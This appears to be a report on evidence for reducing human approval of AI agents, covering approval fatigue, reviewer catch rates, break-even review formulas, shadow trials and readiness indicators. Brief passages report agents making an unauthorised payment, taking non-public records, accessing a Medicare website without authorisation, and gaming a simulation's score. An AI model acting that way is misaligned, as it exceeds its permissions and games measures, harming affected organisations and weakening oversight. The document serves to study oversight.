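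Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling when California barred it from freeways, according to a data analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An agent can therefore improve overall and still lose permission for one kind of work. A company that lets an agent close product lines might withdraw that permission after one conspicuous failure. It would have some reason to, because if the agent had closed only three lines, one failure would be a third of its record.

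### How programmers loosen permissions

Coding agents provide the best data on what people do when nobody plans the stages for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

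Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. Some of this trust looks justified. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle.

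However, someone who reaches 750 sessions has presumably had good experiences with the product. A programmer who lost a week's work to a bad command in session 30 may have stopped using it, so the data would make trust appear to grow more steadily than it does.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the freedom they gave agents depended much more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Some people seem to be trusting and others cautious, whatever the agent is doing, although most of the variation remained unexplained and some of it may come from individuals treating different tasks differently. If people loosened permissions mainly because of evidence, the task should matter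 more, since agents are much better at some tasks than others.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic began making automated approval the default for individual and team plans. A second AI model now checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature, which interrupts users in about 7% of chats, according to the company. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

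### Whether approvers catch mistakes

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that people weren't really checking. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* had earlier reported 93%. The override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that an approver changes or rejects, was therefore 3%. A low override rate can mean that the agent's proposals are sensible or that nobody reads them.

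To find out which, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on coding tasks, without telling them what the study was about. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

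The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. But the gap is very large, and people are bad at checking work even when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which scientists reviewed papers that contained major errors.

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
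|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | A dangerous command | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | A dangerous command | About 5% |
| 203 peer reviewers | Ten major errors | About a third |
| 522 peer reviewers | Nine major errors | 29% |

Developers who review their agents' code carefully may still approve the agents' actions without a close look. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference is not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users may hear about more problems.

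Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, 13 times the rate for individual actions. A proposal to close a product line is much more like a plan than an individual action, so a chief executive would probably give it more thought than a programmer gives to one of many approval prompts in a day. But people can reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, which is easier than finding a mistake in it.

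*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find such mistakes. One task was working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of the 12 attempts they completed. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable. Each study had only 12 participants, but a chief executive with an hour to read a well-argued proposal could easily make the same mistake.

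Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, so approvers may also get worse over time. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so the effect of agents is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a chief executive may check more carefully than the testers did.

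Evidence from software projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular projects. Only 39% had any recorded review, and agents alone had reviewed 59% of those. About one in six therefore had a recorded human review, although some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.

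The developer-analytics company Faros AI found that 31.3% more pull requests went through without review when organisations used AI most than when they used it least, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The median time in review also rose more than fivefold, so reviewers were probably struggling with the volume. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects accepting every agent change unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. At least some projects seem to have become more careful as they gained experience, although reasonable changes to the analysis can reverse conclusions about review, according to the study.

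### Agents that didn't ask

Approval protects an organisation only if the agent stops and asks for it. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without the owner's consent. In others, agents took non-public records from organisations' systems.

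An OpenAI agent also gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. Its task was only to compile public data on medical spending, but when one way of getting access failed, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a software specialist at Monash University, told the newspaper that the monitoring system should have treated this as a warning sign.

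OpenAI responded by tightening its security controls and warning more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. According to The Indian Express, it also began reviewing its data, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that, under a new policy, any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it. But companies that tighten their controls do not always give agents less work, and OpenAI had launched a new agent for businesses only days before it announced the warnings.

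OpenAI says the 19 published cases don't show how often its agents misbehave, and they could be a tiny share of what the agents do. The delays are more worrying, because an organisation can't withdraw an agent's permissions over a failure it hasn't noticed. Four of the cases happened in June, and OpenAI didn't discover three of them until August or September. By contrast, California could act against Waymo within a week because the cars were on a public road.

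Arora also warns that agents can gain access to more tools and systems over time without anyone reconsidering whether they should have it. The appliance company's agent might get access to the sales records in March, the supplier accounts in June and the ordering system in September, each for a good reason. It could then cancel the supplies for an entire product line, even though nobody had proposed giving it that power.

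### What firms let agents decide

Most data on permissions come from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's developer platform, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. There is much less evidence about which business decisions companies let agents make.

Programmers' preferences give a rough idea of what companies might hand over last. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers gave agents a lot of freedom in testing, but only 34% in planning. The researchers also cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept less autonomy from AI on work they were responsible for. Strategic decisions involve both planning and a great deal of responsibility, so they may be among the last that companies hand over.

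Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted in June 2025 that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner sells advice to companies deciding whether to buy this technology, so it has an interest in making the subject seem urgent. The 15% could also consist almost entirely of minor decisions that don't need senior approval, such as routine purchases of packaging.

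### Evidence or habit

Who controls approval seems to largely determine whether it ends because of evidence or habit. In Utah and California, a public body can grant or withdraw permission and doesn't make money from faster decisions. Both states have reacted to evidence, although Utah's thresholds for acne prescriptions are weak. Programmers control many of their own permissions and save time with every prompt they skip, and many loosened approval long before anyone tested whether that was safe. Anthropic did test its automated check before making it the default, but by then habit had made human approval a very poor alternative.

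Competition adds to the pressure to remove approval. Fortune (2026) reports that companies have pushed engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight. Anthropic says business customers who use its automated approval complete about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive teams may also have been the quickest to adopt it. A competitor that sees this figure has a reason to automate approval before it has evidence of its own.

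Failures can lead organisations to bring approval back. After several outages at Amazon, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denied having such a rule and said only one of the incidents involved AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Even if the report was right, Amazon would have brought approval back only after customers had noticed the problem.

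The chief executive will probably still have to approve closing the bread-machine line for some time, because the decision comes up too rarely for the agent to build up a record or for the chief executive to tire of reviewing it. The smaller approvals that lead up to it are more likely to become careless. An analyst might approve the agent's sales forecasts every week, and a manager might approve its monthly list of weak products. After a year of sensible results, both may stop reading closely. When the agent then recommends closing the line, the chief executive could be the first person to examine the figures behind it.

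## What measurements would show that an agent is ready

To have evidence for ending senior approval, a company needs to know how often its agent makes bad decisions and how rare they must be before approval costs more than it saves. It can calculate that threshold in an afternoon, but showing that an agent meets it could take decades.

### When review stops paying

Suppose a US coffee-shop chain considers 20 new sites a year. An agent proposes each one, and an executive reviews the proposal before the chain signs a ten-year lease. A bad site costs the chain $1 million, and each review costs $5,000.

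In 1986 the quality control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule for a similar problem, as Michel Baudin (2017) recounts. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. For the coffee chain, that threshold is $5,000 divided by $1 million, or 0.5%, so the chain should keep reviewing proposals unless the agent gets fewer than one in 200 wrong.

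Deming's rule assumes that inspectors catch every defect. If the executive catches only 40% of bad sites, review saves an average of $400,000 per bad proposal instead of $1 million, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule that accounts for errors that remain after review, and notes that a fuller version might also count errors that reviewers introduce.

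Blocking a good proposal is one of those errors. Suppose the executive blocks 3% of good sites, and each one costs the chain $200,000 in lost profit. Review is then worth keeping while

e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × B

Here e is the agent's error rate, d is the share of bad proposals the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from a bad decision. The cost of a review is c, the share of good proposals the reviewer blocks is f, and the cost of blocking one is B. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

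e = (c + f × B) / (d × L + f × B) = (5,000 + 6,000) / (400,000 + 6,000) ≈ 2.7%

At that rate, 1,000 proposals include 27 bad ones. The executive stops about 11 of them, which saves the chain $10.8 million. But the reviews cost $5 million, and the executive also blocks 29 good sites, which costs the chain another $5.8 million. If the agent's error rate is any lower, the chain loses money by reviewing its proposals.

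The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss, and on whether the cost of blocking a good proposal grows with it:

| Loss from a bad decision | Break-even error rate if blocking a good proposal always costs $200,000 | Break-even error rate if it costs a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 24% | 14% |
| $1 million | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| $10 million | 0.27% | 1.6% |
| $100 million | 0.03% | 1.5% |

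The right-hand column is probably more realistic, since a decision that can lose $100 million can usually make a lot of money too. The threshold then levels off at about 1.5% as decisions get larger. But the formula uses average losses, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million should keep reviewing the agent's decisions even when the agent is well below the break-even rate.

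The threshold also depends on the reviewer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the coffee chain's executive caught mistakes at the same rate, review would cost more than it saved once the agent's error rate fell below 7.7%. An organisation could therefore reach break-even without any improvement in the agent, because its reviewers got worse or review became more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that slow feedback and a shortage of experts can make checking uneconomic even where it is technically possible.

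Before the company drops review, it should see whether a cheaper check would still be worth its cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts, with costs that made a full check worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing, but with a single check it caught about a third of the planted errors, roughly twice as many as a random check would. If a $500 check of the agent's customer forecast caught a third of bad sites and blocked no good ones, it would be worth doing as long as the error rate was above 0.15%.

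Errors can also spread. If nobody notices that the agent has overestimated sales at one branch, it may use the same figure for the next five. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this. In one example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action starts out 20% below the cost of a review, so reviewing would not normally be worthwhile. Because errors spread, the cheapest policy is still to review 92% of actions.

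### How many decisions it takes

It takes about 300 correct decisions in a row to show an error rate below 1%, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would therefore have only about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent decisions right. More generally, if an agent makes no errors in n decisions, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

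*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

At 20 decisions a year, the coffee chain would need 15 years to collect 300. Showing that the agent beats the 2.7% threshold would take about 110 decisions, or five and a half years, and the 0.27% threshold would take about 1,100 decisions, or 55 years. Some uses require even lower error rates. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that agents will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable to work alone in areas such as critical infrastructure. Showing this level of reliability would take between 3,000 and 300,000 decisions without an error.

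These figures are the minimum. If the agent makes one error, the tester needs 473 decisions to show a rate below 1%, which would take the chain almost 24 years. A good agent could easily fail the test, because even with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting 300 decisions in a row right.

The company also has to notice the agent's errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the coffee chain recognises only half of its bad sites, 300 decisions without a known error show only that the true rate is below 2%.

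Bad luck causes the opposite problem. If 10% of sensibly chosen sites fail anyway, perhaps because a rival opens across the street, even a perfect agent would have about 30 failures in 300 decisions. The chain would have to ask experts which failures were the agent's fault, or compare its failure rate with that of human executives. But that comparison would take hundreds of decisions to detect even a ten-point difference in success rates.

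### Faster ways to collect evidence

Companies could pool their records. Fifteen coffee chains that each make 20 decisions a year would together make 300. But if they all use the same model in the same economy, their results aren't independent. If the correlation between any two results is 0.05, 300 decisions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones under the standard formula for correlated data. The chains' sites may also be too different to compare.

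A shared test would make the results easier to compare but less realistic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for banks. A test inside one bank uses its real tools and permissions, so other banks can't easily compare the result with their own. But an agent may behave differently in a real bank than it did on a standard test.

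The coffee chain could also test the agent on old decisions by giving it the documents from 300 past site reviews and asking what it would have done. This could take a week, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. If a branch closed in 2024, for example, the data may contain a local newspaper's report of the closure. Removing the branch's name may not help, because the street and the opening date could identify it. Internal files can also reveal the outcome, for example if someone updated the sales forecast after the branch opened.

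One way to avoid this is to test agents on decisions whose outcomes have never been public. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the study in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, used unpublished research questions for this reason. A company could use confidential decisions or ones made after the model's training ended, though few recent decisions will have produced results yet.

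Even if a model doesn't know how a past decision turned out, the records show only what happened after the choice people made. If an agent would have picked a different site for a chain's new store, the chain has no sales figures for that site. A simulator can estimate the missing results, but only by adding assumptions. *RehearsalBench* (2026) asked models to choose changes to a simulated bank call centre, based on call records from 1999 to 2003, and tested every plan on the same sequence of calls. Most models chose plans worth 5–7% of the cost of changing nothing. On average, they predicted the direction of each effect correctly but overstated the size of several, especially how many customers would call back after talking to an AI voice agent. Scoring only the chosen plans would have missed these errors.

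The last shortcut is to score forecasts that come due before the final result. For each site, the agent could predict the building costs, the opening date, the first month's sales and the number of staff who leave within six months. Fifteen forecasts for each of 20 sites would give 300 in the first year. *AI as an intervention* recommends something similar in medicine, where a trial can measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters.

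Early results can mislead, though. A branch that gives away free coffee may have an excellent first month and close two years later, so the chain should check its older branches to see which early results predicted long-term profit. It should also set the questions itself, because an agent that chooses its own could choose easy ones. Forecasts for one site tend to be right or wrong together, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of forecasts spread across several sites.

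### How a shadow trial works

In a shadow trial, an agent records what it would do while people make the real decisions. The coffee chain could run one like this:

1. Before the trial, the chain writes down which decisions it covers, what counts as an error, and what results would justify giving the agent more freedom.
2. It freezes the agent's model, instructions and tools.
3. For each site, the agent gets the same documents as the executives at the same time.
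4. The agent records its decision, its reasons, its confidence, its forecasts, and whether it would have asked a person for help. Somebody outside the property team keeps this record where the executives can't see it.
5. The executives decide as usual.
6. Experts look for errors in both decisions without knowing which one the agent made.
7. As results arrive, the chain scores the forecasts and examines the sites on which the agent and the executives disagreed.
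8. If the agent meets the targets, it starts to decide the cheapest and most reversible cases alone, and people keep checking a sample, as in Utah's prescription pilots.

Hospitals have used shadow trials to find failures that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On old images, the model scored 0.90 at distinguishing infants who needed surgery from those who didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the shadow trial of 523 kidneys, its score dropped to 0.50, and it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

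The cause was mostly the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, but the new ones were PNGs. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second shadow trial. The doctors never saw the predictions, so no child received the wrong treatment because of the fault.

Shadow trials can also test decisions whose results take a long time to appear, if someone records the predictions in advance. A study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) used a model to list 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services. The existing system had chosen few of the people on the list for rent assistance. But the shadow trial couldn't show whether that assistance would have kept those 22 people in their homes, so the researchers planned a randomised trial.

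The coffee chain would have a similar problem. If the executives and the agent agree on 16 of 20 sites, only the other four can show who chooses better. The chain will find out who was right about any of those four that the executives approved, but not about the ones that only the agent approved, because it won't open them. A shadow trial can therefore show that an agent avoids bad sites, but not that it finds good sites that people overlook. To test that, the chain would have to open a few of the disputed sites, ideally chosen at random.

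The trial also doesn't test how the agent copes with the results of its own errors, because each new case starts from the situation the executives' decisions created. A company may also be tempted to end the trial too early. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a 90-day plan for a small company's first agent and calls shadow mode the plan's most important discipline. It says shadow mode can reveal missing data, needless escalations, and corrections that employees have been making without telling anyone. Ninety days may be enough to find those faults, but it is far too short to judge a decision to sign a ten-year lease.

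### Seven indicators

A shadow trial with a few planted errors can provide all the indicators below. The readings are suggestions for the coffee chain, since no accepted standard exists.

| Indicator | What it measures | Reading that would count | How it could mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate weighted by severity | Average loss from errors per decision | Upper 95% limit below about $27,000, and no error above an agreed size | An average can hide a disaster, and a lenient grader can call serious errors minor |
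| Agreement across repeated runs | Whether the same facts lead to the same decision | Five identical decisions in five runs for 95% of sites, even with reworded instructions | An agent that rejects every site agrees with itself perfectly |
| Calibration | Whether events happen as often as the agent predicts | Events it calls 80% likely happen 75–85% of the time, over at least 300 forecasts | The agent can make easy forecasts or give every site the same probability |
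| Correct escalation | Whether it refers the right cases to people | It refers 90% of its bad proposals and under a third of its good ones | It can escalate everything difficult and take credit for the rest |
| Unprompted repair | Whether it finds and fixes errors without a hint | It fixes 90% of planted errors and changes under 1% of correct figures | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
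| Override rate, and whether overrides were right | How often approvers change or reject proposals, and whether they improve them | Few overrides, by approvers who catch most planted errors | Approvers may have stopped reading |
| Results against human decision-makers | Whether it chooses better than the people it would replace | At least as good on the same decisions, with no more severe failures | The company can compare it with weak executives or give people the harder cases |

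The $27,000 in the first row is the break-even error rate of 2.7% multiplied by the $1 million loss. Measuring losses in money keeps large and small ones in proportion, which simpler scales can fail to do. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which explains the scoring behind its reliability tracker, gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, so four minor violations count as much as one severe one. On that scale, buying four slightly overpriced coffee machines could count as much as signing a ten-year lease on a building that floods.

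Agreement between repeated runs is the easiest indicator to collect. *The Checking Problem* (2026) points out that running the same input three times takes almost no effort, yet few pilots report how easily people can detect a tool's errors. But high agreement doesn't show that a decision is good. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) warns that researchers rely on agreement between tests because it gives a definite answer from a small sample, even though that answer doesn't measure quality. Repeated runs also can't replace new decisions in the 300, because an agent that is wrong about a site will often be wrong about it every time.

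Measuring calibration takes more data. If an agent makes 20 forecasts with 80% confidence, it should get 16 right on average, but a perfectly calibrated agent could easily get as few as 13 or as many as 19. The chain should also measure discrimination, which is whether the agent gives higher chances to the sites that succeed, since an agent that gives every site a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated if 90% of sites succeed.

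### Which cases to escalate

Two agents with nearly the same error rate can need different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human help, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of its cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to refer 29.6%. The researchers chose each system's rule for referring cases on one set of cases and tested it unchanged on another, so a rule couldn't pass just by suiting the first set.

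An agent can be ready for part of a job if it escalates the right cases to people. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) had an AI system answer questions about financial reports and used experts' judgements to decide which answers it could release without review. As the experts judged more answers, the share it could release rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%, below the 5% limit. Simpler rules, which released answers when an AI checker consistently gave them high scores, either exceeded that limit or released almost nothing.

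Their method works because the experts judge the answers that the rule would release. If the coffee chain plans to let its agent approve only small suburban branches, it can learn little from the agent's good record at airports. It also shouldn't try 50 escalation rules and keep the one with the best score, because one is likely to score well by luck. For this reason, Cho and Sun use a stricter test when they compare several rules.

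Tests of unprompted repair need a similar check for false alarms. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that AI models reviewing their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewers tested, but also rejected 35% of their correct answers. They made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different family of models. An agent could find every planted error in a sales forecast by questioning every number, so the chain should measure how many correct figures the agent changes as well as how many errors it fixes.

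### Testing the approver

A low override rate may only mean that nobody reads the proposals, so the company has to test its approvers too. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. They also suggest sending approvers some test proposals that contain a serious error, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If an executive approves a 40-page site report in 90 seconds and misses the planted error, the company shouldn't count that approval as evidence that the agent was right.

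The same test supplies two numbers in the break-even formula. The planted bad proposals show what share of errors the executive catches, and good proposals, checked by independent experts, show what share the executive wrongly blocks. But the chain can't plant many bad proposals without wasting the executive's time or making every proposal look suspicious. If the executive catches four out of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74% at 95% confidence. The break-even error rate could then range from 1.5% to almost 9%, so the chain may be about as unsure of that target as it is of the agent's own error rate.

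Overrides are hard to judge because nobody learns how a branch would have done at a site the executive blocked. Independent experts could review the blocked proposals, or the chain could let a small random sample of low-cost ones go ahead. If the sampled sites do as well as those the executive approved, the overrides probably aren't helping.

### Keeping the scores honest

Once an indicator is used to decide whether an agent gets more freedom, people have a reason to improve the score without improving the agent. A developer can train on the test. A manager who wants to save money can reclassify severe errors as moderate ones. The agent may also learn to produce whatever raises its score, as agents did in the start-up simulation when they ran down the business to finish with more cash. If the coffee chain judged sites by their first-year profit, it would probably get sites with cheap short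 leases and little room to grow.

Several safeguards make this harder. The chain can set a minimum for each indicator before the trial, so that excellent calibration can't make up for a disastrous error. It can keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. It can also bring in an independent assessor, because companies and vendors both have incentives to describe their agents favourably, as Hsu and colleagues note. In their scheme, an agent's overall level of assurance is the lowest level it has for any part of the evidence, so a company can't use an outside audit of the agent's permissions to hide that nobody has tested its approvers.

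Good results also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily cancel an agent's certificate if the company gives the agent a new kind of work or more powerful actions, removes an important control, or changes the model in a way that could affect the agent's behaviour. Developers now release new models every few months, so the coffee chain would probably replace its agent many times during a 15-year test. If the chain combines the results from different models, it assumes that each new model is at least as reliable as the last, but if it starts again with each model, it will never get beyond the first few dozen decisions.
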